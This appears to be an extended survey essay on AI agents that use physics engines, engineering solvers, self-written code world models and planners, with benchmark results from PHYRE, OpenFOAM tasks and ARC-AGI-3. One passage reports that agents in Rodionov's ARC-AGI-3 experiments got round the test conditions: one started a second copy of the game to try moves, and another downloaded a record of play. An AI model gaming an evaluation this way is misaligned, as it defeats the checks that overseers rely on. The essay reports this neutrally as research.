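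The study tested five Qwen models on three physics games. In PHYRE the model places a ball so that two other objects touch, in I-PHYRE it removes supports so that a ball falls out of the scene, and in PoolTool it tries to pot the nine-ball. Each model had up to ten attempts at each task and got feedback from the simulated run, either as images or as the opening image plus a list of events. The table gives percentage success rates for the smallest and largest of the dense models.

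| Model | Feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | PoolTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | Images | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Events named by people | 9 | 36 | 70 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Images | 13 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Events named by people | 22 | 56 | 86 |

At pool, the 2-billion-parameter model given named events beat the 27-billion-parameter model given images. Both models had the simulator, so the difference comes from the form of its output. Names proposed by a language model worked about as well as names proposed by people, which suggests that an agent could name the events itself. However, the detectors learned for one game do not work for another.

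*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without simulation. The questions were about videos of bouncing balls and of coloured fluids running past sticks into containers. Some were about properties, such as which fluid was denser, some about what would happen next, and some about what would happen if, say, the pink stick were missing. For these counterfactual questions, an image generator removed the stick from the opening frame, the video model LTX-Video continued the altered scene, and the language model answered from the resulting video.

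On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation beat step-by-step reasoning by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about the balls' properties, step-by-step reasoning did better by 27 points. This makes sense because the original video already shows how a ball bounces, and an invented continuation can only add errors. Results were mixed on questions about what would happen next.

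How Gemini read the simulated video mattered as much as having it. It scored 54 per cent on the fluid counterfactuals when it read the video with low reasoning effort and 44 per cent with high effort. Wang and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide which questions needed simulation. When they tried Gemini in that role instead, it nearly always classified simulation as unnecessary.

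This is direct evidence that simulating how an altered scene unfolds helps with counterfactual questions. It is weaker evidence that physics engines would help, because LTX-Video learned from footage how scenes tend to continue and has no physical laws coded into it.

### Agents that run engineering solvers

Engineers use more computationally intensive programs, called solvers, to predict the flow of air around a building or the stress in a beam. The user divides the space or structure into small cells (a *mesh*), chooses equations for effects too small for the mesh to capture, and sets the *boundary conditions*, which specify what happens at the edges, such as how fast air enters or whether the end of a beam can move. Many wrong choices don't prevent the simulation from finishing normally.

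Agents using OpenFOAM produce simulations that run far more often than they produce correct ones. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) found that models working from a single prompt succeeded in almost none of its cases. The best agent it tested scored 0.836 out of 1 for producing cases that ran, but only 34 per cent of its basic cases and 25 per cent of its advanced ones met the full standard, which included physical accuracy. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reported that an agent called FlamePilot succeeded in seven of the 16 advanced cases (43.8 per cent), compared with four for the best earlier agent.

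In November 2026, *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues) compared four agents, all built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It used 126 tasks from the existing FoamBench and added 100 harder ones, including supersonic jets, collapsing bubbles and pumps. A task counted as a success only if the run finished, the numerical solution was stable and otherwise sound, and the requested quantities were correct. Each table cell gives the success rate as a percentage, first for FoamBench and then for the harder set.

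| Agent | Run finished | Numerically sound | Right quantities | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 29 / 8 | 23 / 6 | 6 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 60 / 27 | 37 / 21 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| ChatCFD | 35 / 13 | 33 / 11 | 17 / 0 | 17 / 0 |
| EasyFoam | 98 / 72 | 75 / 62 | 44 / 7 | 41 / 6 |

EasyFoam, the team's own agent, finished 72 of the harder tasks and got 6 right. Of its results, 56 were numerically sound but failed on the requested quantities. In 51 of those, the agent had extracted the requested measurements, but their values disagreed with the reference. Someone who checked only that the solver had finished and looked stable would have accepted all 56.

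The reference values come from simulations the team set up, so a "right" answer is one that agrees with an expert's run rather than with a measured flow. An agent that made a different but defensible modelling choice could fail. The rival agents' low scores also depend on the test conditions. Foam-Agent's developers had reported that 88 per cent of its runs on 110 of the FoamBench cases finished.

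Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, checked whether an independent program could recompute an agent's reported figures from the solver's raw output. They set 30 tasks on wind around buildings, each marked out of 100, with up to 60 marks for complete files and records and 40 for the numbers. A basic agent scored at least 60 on 28 tasks but earned marks for the numbers on only 6. With added software that checked its files against the task's requirements and returned errors for repair, the agent earned marks for the numbers on 17 tasks, and its average number of steps fell from 130 to 105. It earned full marks on three tasks.

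### Which set-up errors recur

Most of the 101 distinct errors that Qu's software caught were clerical. Files were missing or unreadable in 62 cases, and in 15 the reported figures did not match the raw data. Physics errors made up fewer of these cases but were harder to catch. In one task, on air rising over warm ground, the agent set the wrong heat flow at the ground. The automatic file checks passed, but a second call to the language model, which reviewed the evidence, found the mistake, and the agent had to rerun all three simulations.

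Boundary conditions also cause errors in structural analysis, where agents otherwise do much better. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reported reliability above 99 per cent for an agent that turned beam problems into code. One of the agent's two main kinds of error involved a beam with a hinge at its left end, a roller under its middle and its right half hanging free, which the agent sometimes replaced with a more common arrangement.

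For example, suppose a 4-metre beam carries 10 kilonewtons per metre and the agent moves the roller to the right end, where beams usually have it.

| | Roller under the middle (as asked) | Roller at the right end (as usual) |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the hinge | 0 kN | 20 kN |
| Load on the roller | 40 kN | 20 kN |
| Bending moment at the middle | −20 kN·m | +20 kN·m |

The bending moment has the same size in both cases, so checking whether the number looks reasonable would not catch the error. Its sign is opposite, so the top of the beam stretches in the first case and the bottom in the second. Concrete cracks when it stretches, so builders put steel bars on the side that stretches, and a builder who relied on the wrong run would put them on the wrong side.

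The agent in *MarkovSim* (2026) ran six structural and thermal problems three times each. Sixteen of the 18 runs came within 10 per cent of the reference. One produced no result, and the other gave about −0.98 times the reference (an error of −198 per cent), so its size was nearly right but its sign was wrong.

When a structural problem is given as a drawing, agents have more difficulty identifying the supports than the joints. *VFEAgent* (2026) compared its own system with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o at reading such drawings. The four scored 0.75 to 0.82 out of 1 at locating joints, but 0.46 to 0.60 at detecting boundary conditions.

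Yin and colleagues describe a task that called for 500 iterations. The agent entered that number, but the solver stopped normally after 145 because the file the agent had started from still contained a tutorial's stopping rule. EasyFoam found the rule, deleted it and passed the task. A version of EasyFoam without the repair step also identified the rule but left it in place.

These cases are relevant to the claim that agents act on habit, which is the third step of the counterfactual-simulation objection. The solver makes the prediction, but the agent still describes the problem to it, and can do so out of habit by using the usual support or the tutorial's settings. The risk is greatest for an unprecedented plan, because the usual settings come from cases unlike it.

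Agents in late 2026 could probably do better than these low success rates suggest. Yin's and Qu's teams both used inexpensive DeepSeek models, and stronger models are far better at operating scientific software. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested models on 146 tasks, a minority of which used OpenFOAM or ANSYS, another engineering package. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 73.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 57.4, against 26.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Better instructions also help. After EasyFoam revised its own written guidance based on earlier failures, it succeeded on five of 25 unseen tasks from the harder set, up from two.

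### LeCun's case for abstraction

LeCun would object to this approach even if the simulator were set up perfectly. His slides list world simulators and digital twins (detailed software copies of a particular machine or place) among the things world models should not be. He thinks a world model should be an "action-conditioned predictor" working in an abstract representation, meaning that it predicts a summary of the next state and ignores irrelevant or unpredictable details. He would also prefer it to be differentiable, so that a planner can calculate which small change to an action would improve the result instead of trying changes at random.

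LeCun argues that a detailed model preserves everything about the next moment, but over long periods it becomes inaccurate or requires too much computation. A more abstract model can predict further ahead because it predicts less detail. He illustrates this with levels of description that run from quantum fields through molecules and organisms up to societies, and he describes science as a search for the right level.

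An agent can accept all of this and still use ordinary software by choosing a coarse simulator. The operator of the reservoir wants to know when the water will reach the top of the dam. If the reservoir can hold another 10 million cubic metres, and 900 cubic metres flow in each second while 600 flow out, it will fill in about 9.3 hours. Releasing 700 a second extends that to 13.9 hours. A fluid solver would also predict the eddies along the shore, which are irrelevant to the decision. The coarse model, which fits in one line of code, is an abstract predictor of an action's effects.

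The evidence partly supports this reply. The beam agent was highly reliable on problems for which engineers settled the right abstraction long ago, treating the beam as a line with a stiffness. Memery and Subr's results support LeCun's view that detail gets in the way, but they also show that an agent can keep a detailed engine and summarise its output. A Qwen model potted the ball in 81 per cent of tasks with event detectors from the evolutionary search, 73 per cent with detectors written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 46 per cent with images.

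Agents are less dependable when they must decide how much detail a question needs. In *PhysMent*, Qwen 3.5 failed to set a pendulum swinging and used the textbook formula for its period, which came within 0.3 per cent of the correct value. DeepSeek R1 took a similar shortcut with the ramp, but this skipped the experiment that the question required. Setting up a fluid dynamics simulation includes choosing how to approximate turbulence, and some of EasyFoam's failures involved the flow close to walls, where that choice matters a great deal. None of these experiments scored an agent's choice between a coarse and a detailed simulator of the same system, so the reply remains untested where it is most needed.

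LeCun's alternative has not yet shown an advantage in this setting. V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind he recommends, slightly lowered o3's success on household tasks in the small test described earlier. His case is stronger for systems such as cells or jet engines with thousands of sensors, where data are plentiful and nobody can write equations for the whole system.

Ready-made engines cover systems whose laws someone has already coded, including rigid bodies, fluids, structures and heat. Within that range, they answer the objection about foresight because they can predict the results of untried actions. The equations for water passing a gate hold even if no one has opened that gate in such a storm. Small errors in the starting conditions can still ruin a long forecast of a chaotic system. An engine that predicts the flood also cannot predict whether people downstream will obey an order to leave,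 or how any other system will behave if the agent would first have to discover its rules.

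## Writing the simulator as a program

When nobody has coded a system's rules, an agent can try to discover them and write the simulator itself. This program is called an *executable world model*, and the agent revises it as it learns more. The agent first takes a few actions in the real system and records the results. It then writes code to reproduce those results, runs the code on the recorded actions, and fixes it wherever the output differs from the record. Once the program reproduces the record, the agent can use it to test plans before acting.

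### How replay exposes a wrong rule

The checking step is called *replay verification*. Suppose an agent is playing an unfamiliar game in which a figure stands on a row of numbered squares, with a wall on square 0. The figure starts on square 3, and the agent presses LEFT three times. The table compares the figure's position after each press with the positions predicted by four possible rules. Each prediction starts from the square the figure was actually on before that press.

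| Press | What happened | LEFT always moves one square | LEFT does nothing | LEFT moves one square unless a wall is in the way | LEFT works only twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule that LEFT always moves the figure fails on the third press. An agent that looked only at that press might decide that LEFT does nothing, but replaying the whole record rules this out too. The last two rules both fit the record, so passing replay does not prove that a rule is right. The agent should prefer the rule about walls, because it does not require counting earlier presses and would apply to every wall in the game.

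### WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS

Two systems from 2024 established this method for language models. In one of them, WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, a language model writes Python code for the actions, their effects and the rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with systems in which the language model itself simulates each step. Once WorldCoder has its program, planning is fast because it needs no further calls to the language model. Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in two simple grid worlds, where the agent collected its own experience and revised the program whenever it did not match that experience.

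*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced GIF-MCTS, a method for writing simulators as programs, and tested it on 18 standard environments. The language model received a written description of each environment and, in most cases, ten recorded runs. It could generate new code, improve a program using a step the program had predicted wrongly, or fix a program that crashed. A tree search chose which program to work on next, favouring those that had matched more of the recorded runs while still trying others. A program's accuracy was its average score, across all steps, for predicting the next state, the reward, and whether the run had ended.

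With ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, the programs averaged 91 per cent accuracy in environments with a fixed set of actions. A planner using them improved on random play by 81 per cent as much as it did using the real environment. In environments with continuous actions, such as controlling the joints of a simulated body, accuracy was 40 per cent and the planner achieved 26 per cent of the improvement it made using the real environment. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the programs call ready-made physics simulators.

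High accuracy did not guarantee good plans. In a simplified game about fighting monsters, a program written by GPT-4 Turbo was 71 per cent accurate but gave the planner only 31 per cent of the possible gain. After 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, the program was perfect and the planner did as well as with the real game. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap between accuracy and planning to poor predictions of how runs end. Winning states are rare in the recorded runs, so a program may predict ordinary moves well without ever predicting a win, which leaves the planner with no winning state to search for.

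### Games without instructions

Dainese's system relied heavily on the description it received, and nobody can write one for a system whose rules nobody knows. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games released in March 2026, provides no such description. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but must discover what these actions do and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

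Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. It published 25 and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human's. If the median person who finished a level on first seeing the game needed h actions and the agent needed a, the agent's score for the level is

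(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more: the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 20 actions for each. An agent that finishes the first three in 20, 40 and 100 actions, then gets stuck, scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 15, or 10.8 per cent.

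ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, so an agent can simulate many moves in code without losing points. ARC-AGI-3 therefore favours agents that simulate. In Qian's experiment, by contrast, each simulation used up a turn.

### An agent that writes the rules in Python

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Sergey Rodionov of SingularityNET gave Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a workspace with three main Python files. The first predicts what each action will do. The second translates between the screen and the program's internal description of the game. The third searches for a winning sequence of moves. The files start as templates, and the agent fills them in as it plays.

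Rodionov also supplied two checking programs. One replays earlier attempts and reports any screen that the agent's program fails to reproduce. The other checks that the planner can find a winning sequence inside the agent's program for levels the agent has already finished. Another helper carries out a plan in the real game and stops if a prediction is wrong.

Between stretches of play, a simple control script repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with shared rules. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest total length when the explanation is added to the evidence encoded with its help. In the wall example, these prompts would favour the rule about walls over the one that counts presses.

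On the 25 public games, the agent averaged 41.29 per cent and finished 8 games with GPT-5.4, and averaged 58.12 per cent and finished 15 with GPT-5.5. The results varied widely. In the game dc22, the GPT-5.5 agent spent 1,586 actions on the first level without finishing it, while the weaker GPT-5.4 agent finished four levels. Rodionov suspects that agents sometimes commit too early to a wrong set of rules, then keep refining it and planning within it instead of considering alternatives. He suggests having them keep several rival programs and choose actions that would distinguish between them.

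Before Rodionov tightened the test conditions, some agents had found easier ways to learn what their moves would lead to. One running GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Another, running GPT-5.5, appears to have downloaded a record of play from the web. Rodionov blocked these methods and discarded the results. The second copy would have been an exact simulator, but an agent facing an unprecedented situation has no such copy.

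*Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamTeam, an NVIDIA system that divides the work among six language-model agents. One agent reads the screen and another maintains the game's rules as a program. Two more propose strategies and experiments, a critic looks for mistakes, and a leader chooses the action. The program must make a prediction before each move. If the prediction is wrong, the agents repair the program and replay earlier moves to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. In the game tu93, the program predicted that an obstacle would only block the player, but touching it ended the attempt, so the agents changed the rule to make the obstacle deadly.

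DreamTeam averaged 38.4 per cent over two runs of the public games, compared with 36 per cent for the previous best agent tested under the same rules. It used 31 per cent fewer actions per game, as we would expect if it tested moves in its program first. But the two systems differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the program contributed.

### Taking the program away

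In July, Rodionov (2026) tested that directly in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. He compared four variants of a simpler version of his agent, each adding something to the one before.

1. The textual variant keeps a written description of the game's rules.
2. The executable variant must also maintain a simulator and a planner as code, organised however it likes.
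3. The simplification variant also receives the repeated requests to simplify its code.
4. The verification variant also receives templates and checking programs, and must reproduce the recorded screens exactly.

The verifier in the fourth variant is stricter than the table about the wall. It starts from the opening screen of each attempt and runs the program through all the recorded moves, so an early mistake carries forward. Every cell must match once any animation has finished. The agent has to run this check itself because the control script doesn't enforce it.

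Rodionov ran each variant with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, which control how much text a model writes to itself before answering. The table gives average percentage scores on the 25 public games. The last column gives the verification variant's cost as a multiple of the textual variant's. Cost is the amount of text the model processed and wrote, weighted by price.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Executable minus textual | Relative cost of verification |
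|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −0.62 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +4.05 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | −7.69 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | −2.81 | 3.26 |

Requiring a simulator did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the agents did worse. Rodionov thinks this is because maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing. The requests to simplify then raised scores by 3 to 8 points in three settings but lowered them by 3 points in the weakest, perhaps because repeated rewriting hurts when the agent doesn't yet have a stable idea of the rules.

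Full verification came first in every setting. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so the advantage is probably real. Its source is less clear because the fourth variant received templates and diagnostic programs along with the replay requirement, and Rodionov did not test these separately. He also did not test verification without the requests to simplify.

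The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because each variant played each game only once per setting. In the game r11l, the verification variant with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.76 per cent, while the simplification variant scored 100 per cent. One such failure lowers the average over 25 games by almost 4 points. Of the four differences between the executable and textual variants, only the 7.69-point loss is clearly larger than the effect of one such failure.

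### When a stronger model needs the program less

A follow-up used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an updated version of the agent. At extra-high effort, the textual variant scored 92.34 per cent and the verification variant 98.97 per cent. At maximum effort, they scored 95.97 and 98.77 per cent. The verification variant again cost about three times as much as the textual one.

The number of levels finished shows the trend more clearly than the scores do. The public games have 183 levels in total.

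| Model and effort | Levels finished, textual | Levels finished, verification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 98 | 105 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 112 | 138 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 147 | 161 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 166 | 171 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 178 | 183 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 183 | 183 | 0 |

The weakest setting gained little from verification, perhaps because that agent struggled to write a good program. As the settings got stronger, the advantage peaked and then fell to zero. Part of the fall was inevitable, since there are only 183 levels to finish. But the textual variant finished all 183 without maintaining a simulator, and it used 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The verification variant used 7,758, so the program still saved actions.

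These results count against the claim that language models have only habits, because the agent must have predicted the effects of many of its moves before making them. An agent with only habits would need a separate simulator to predict what an unfamiliar button does in a new position, even if its model were stronger. Blind trial and error could not explain the results either, because it would take far more actions than people need.

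It may not have made all those predictions without running code, though. Every variant could write and run Python, and the textual agents could write scratch programs and throw them away. The experiment therefore measures the value of having to maintain a simulator, but doesn't show how agents would do without code. The newer models may also have remembered the games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the public games, and although Rodionov hid the games' names, a model might recognise one by its appearance.

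### Results on the hidden games

Official tests on the hidden games reduce both problems. In the standard set-up, a model gets no tools. It sees the game, replies with a move and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A company could still run tools behind its own interface, where the testers can't see them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026, at 0.50 per cent.

Some of the early failures looked like habit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the two models' play records on the public games. According to Rodionov's summary, the models sometimes noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, applied ideas from a familiar game that did not fit the new one, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped with the next.

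Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's software. This set-up preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The model scored 96.7 per cent with it even at the lowest reasoning setting. The standard set-up therefore measures, in large part, how well a model can keep track of a game through its own notes. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the set-ups.

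Testers disagreed about which set-ups were fair. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.78 per cent in ARC Prize's test in July, and OpenAI responded with results obtained under different settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects software made specifically for the benchmark, a category that includes Rodionov's agents.

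GPT-6 Astra's notes help to explain its success. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. At maximum effort in the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This result is better evidence of prediction than the result from Rodionov's textual variant, because the test included hidden games and Astra had no code interpreter.

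ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to run code. In tu93, the game with the deadly obstacle, Astra wrote one program to find routes through the maze, one with rules for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra wrote by itself much of what Rodionov's agent received as templates.

Training may have helped the models with this particular kind of test. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a company could generate many similar games and train on them, and argues that something similar happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. Even so, a model trained to work out a game's rules and plan with them is still predicting, and the objection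 treats prediction as the opposite of habit. The skill may not carry over to systems that look nothing like these games.

Weaker models remain far behind. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82 per cent and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81 per cent. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where teams ran small open models, the leading entry at the end of June was The Duck, which plays by writing and running Python. But ARC Prize (2026) reports that the second- and third-placed entries just looked at the screen and picked moves, and that The Duck's makers found that hand-built tools made it worse. For these weaker models too, letting the model write its own code seems more useful than telling it which code to write.

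### What small games leave out

A short, exactly correct simulator exists for every game in ARC-AGI-3, because its designers wrote the games as Python programs. An agent only has to find an equivalent program. No program of manageable length exactly reproduces a river valley or a financial market, so an agent modelling one of these must decide what to leave out, which it never has to do for the games.

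The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one mismatch in replay proves the program wrong. When chance is involved, a correct program can also produce mismatches. Suppose a dam has come through 20 large storms without overtopping. A program that sets the chance of overtopping at 2 per cent per storm would produce that record 67 per cent of the time, and one that sets it at 10 per cent would produce it 12 per cent of the time. The record rules out neither program, yet in the reservoir example the two lead to opposite decisions. Dainese and colleagues name chance and hidden information as the main obstacles to extending their method, because there is then no single correct output to check the program against.

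Another difference is that a game pauses while the agent thinks, which a storm or a rival company would not do. Rodionov's agents typically took more than four hours per game. The games also contain no people who change their behaviour when they learn of the agent's plan.

The biggest difference is that the games permit failure. An agent that loses can restart the level, and the only penalty is that the extra actions lower its score. The benchmark therefore rewards agents for needing few experiments, whereas the counterfactual-simulation objection concerns plans in which the decisive experiment is impossible. DreamTeam learned that the obstacle in tu93 was deadly by walking into it. Its program had predicted that contact would be harmless, and nothing in the record until then had contradicted that prediction.

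## Searching the simulator for a plan

A simulator predicts what a given sequence of actions would do, but a planner has to choose which sequences to try. With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d sequences, which soon becomes too many to try even with fast software. At 1,000 rollouts a second, trying all 100 million sequences of eight steps with ten choices each would take about 28 hours. The planner therefore has to find a good sequence while trying only a small share of them. Some planners sample rollouts and concentrate on the moves that turn out well. Others use written rules about what each action requires and changes.

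### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds up a record of moves and their results by repeating four steps.

1. Select: starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves in the record.
2. Expand: on reaching a position that is not yet in the record, add it.
3. Roll out: play on from there, often at random, until the game ends.
4. Back up: add the result to the record of every move on the path.

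When time runs out, the planner usually plays the move it has tried most often. In step 1, a standard way to score a move is

w / n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried the move, w is how many of those tries ended in a win, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few tries.

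Suppose c is 1, move A has won 6 of 10 tries and move B has won 2 of 4. A scores 1.11 and B scores 1.31, so the search tries B next even though A has the better average. If B then loses twice, its score falls to 1.01 and the search returns to A, which now scores 1.13. On an opponent's turn, the search favours the moves that are best for the opponent.

### Classical planning

Classical planning starts from a list of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what it changes). *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) gives the example of a ferry that must swap two cars between two docks.

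| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board a car | Car and ferry at the same dock, ferry empty | The car is on the ferry |
| Sail | None | The ferry is at the other dock |
| Unload | A car on the ferry | The car is at the ferry's dock |

If the ferry starts beside car 1, it can either board car 1 or sail empty. The planner works out which state each action leads to, then which states follow from those, and stops when it reaches the goal. It finds a plan of six actions: board car 1, sail, unload, board car 2, sail back and unload. The number of possible action sequences is unlimited, because the ferry could sail back and forth forever. But the problem has only 16 states, and a planner that records the states it has visited needs to examine each of them only once. For larger problems, planners also estimate which states are closest to the goal and explore those first.

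Most classical planners read two files written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). The *domain file* defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the *problem file* lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. If both files are correct, any plan the planner returns will work.

### The model translates and a planner solves

In 2023, GPT-4 was better at describing such problems than at solving them. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave it a puzzle with five stacked blocks, and its plan put a block on one that already had another on top.

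They therefore used GPT-4 as a translator. A human expert writes the domain file in advance and supplies one worked example of a problem file. GPT-4 turns a new description into a problem file, the Fast Downward planner solves it, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English. The design assumes that the agent can already identify when to call the planner.

The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method found a valid plan, with 20 tasks in each domain. GPT-4 alone also had an example to follow.

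| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

Most of the failures came from errors in the problem files. In the floor-painting tasks, for example, GPT-4 left tiles unconnected, which made the problems unsolvable. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain.

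In a demonstration with a home robot, the planner found a plan with a lower travel cost than GPT-4's. The robot had to take a bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. GPT-4's plan was to deliver the bottle and come back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. The planner's solution was to put the bottle down beside the can, throw the can away and pick the bottle up again, at a cost of 22.

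### The model writes the rules and tree search plays

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model more of the work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a game's rules in English, along with records of five games played at random, and wrote a Python program with these functions:

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Legal actions | The moves a player may make in a given state |
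| Next state | The state after a move, and whether the game has ended |
| Payoff | What each player has won or lost |
| Chance | The probabilities of dice rolls and card draws |
| Observation | What each player can see |
| Hidden history | One possible course of the game, including unseen cards, that fits what the player has seen |

Gemini repaired the program by replay verification, with a limit of 500 calls. Tree search then ran 1,000 simulations before each move. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tree search can use such a program without further training if the program's rules are correct.

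The last function lets the search handle hidden cards. Suppose a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. Each simulation gives the opponent either the jack or the queen. The search pools the results of both cases, because the player can't tell them apart and so can't choose a different move for each.

The team tested the agent on ten games, four of them invented for the study so that no code for them existed online. Its opponents were a player that moved at random, a tree search that used the game's true code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The table shows the results against Gemini in the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 100 games in each seat. An asterisk marks an invented game.

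| Game | Wins going first | Wins going second | Wins by forfeit (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Connect Four | 100 | 100 | 2 / 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 89 | 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Generalised chess* | 100 | 100 | 92 / 97 |
| Quadranto* | 91 | 75 | 16 / 0 |
| Hand of War* | 35 | 33 | 16 / 0 |

All the other games of tic-tac-toe were draws. In Hand of War, a card game, the agent lost more often than it won.

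A player forfeited if it made an illegal move or no move at all, and the arena did not show players which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results therefore show mainly that Gemini did not reliably follow the rules. The wins in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence for search, since almost none came from forfeits. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with its own programs, and tree search beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

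The other three games were scored in points. The agent did better than Gemini at bargaining and, on average, at a simplified form of poker. It beat Gemini easily at gin rummy only because Gemini forfeited at least 99 per cent of the games. The agent's gin rummy program still got about a quarter of unseen moves wrong after 500 calls, and the agent forfeited 94 per cent of its games against the tree search that used the true code.

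At backgammon, the agent lost to that opponent in 92 games out of 100 when it went first and 93 when it went second. These results contradict Lehrach and colleagues' description of the two as about equal in the games without hidden information. The agent's backgammon program had passed 99.9 per cent of the tests on unseen moves, but rare errors can still mislead a search.

### The model proposes and critics check

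*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the language model search for a plan and outside programs, called critics, check it. One critic might check a budget and another a timetable. The model suggests a whole plan, and the critics test it. If the plan for the ferry begins by boarding car 2, a critic reports that car 2 is at the other dock, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every critic that tests correctness accepts the plan, or when the system reaches its limit on attempts.

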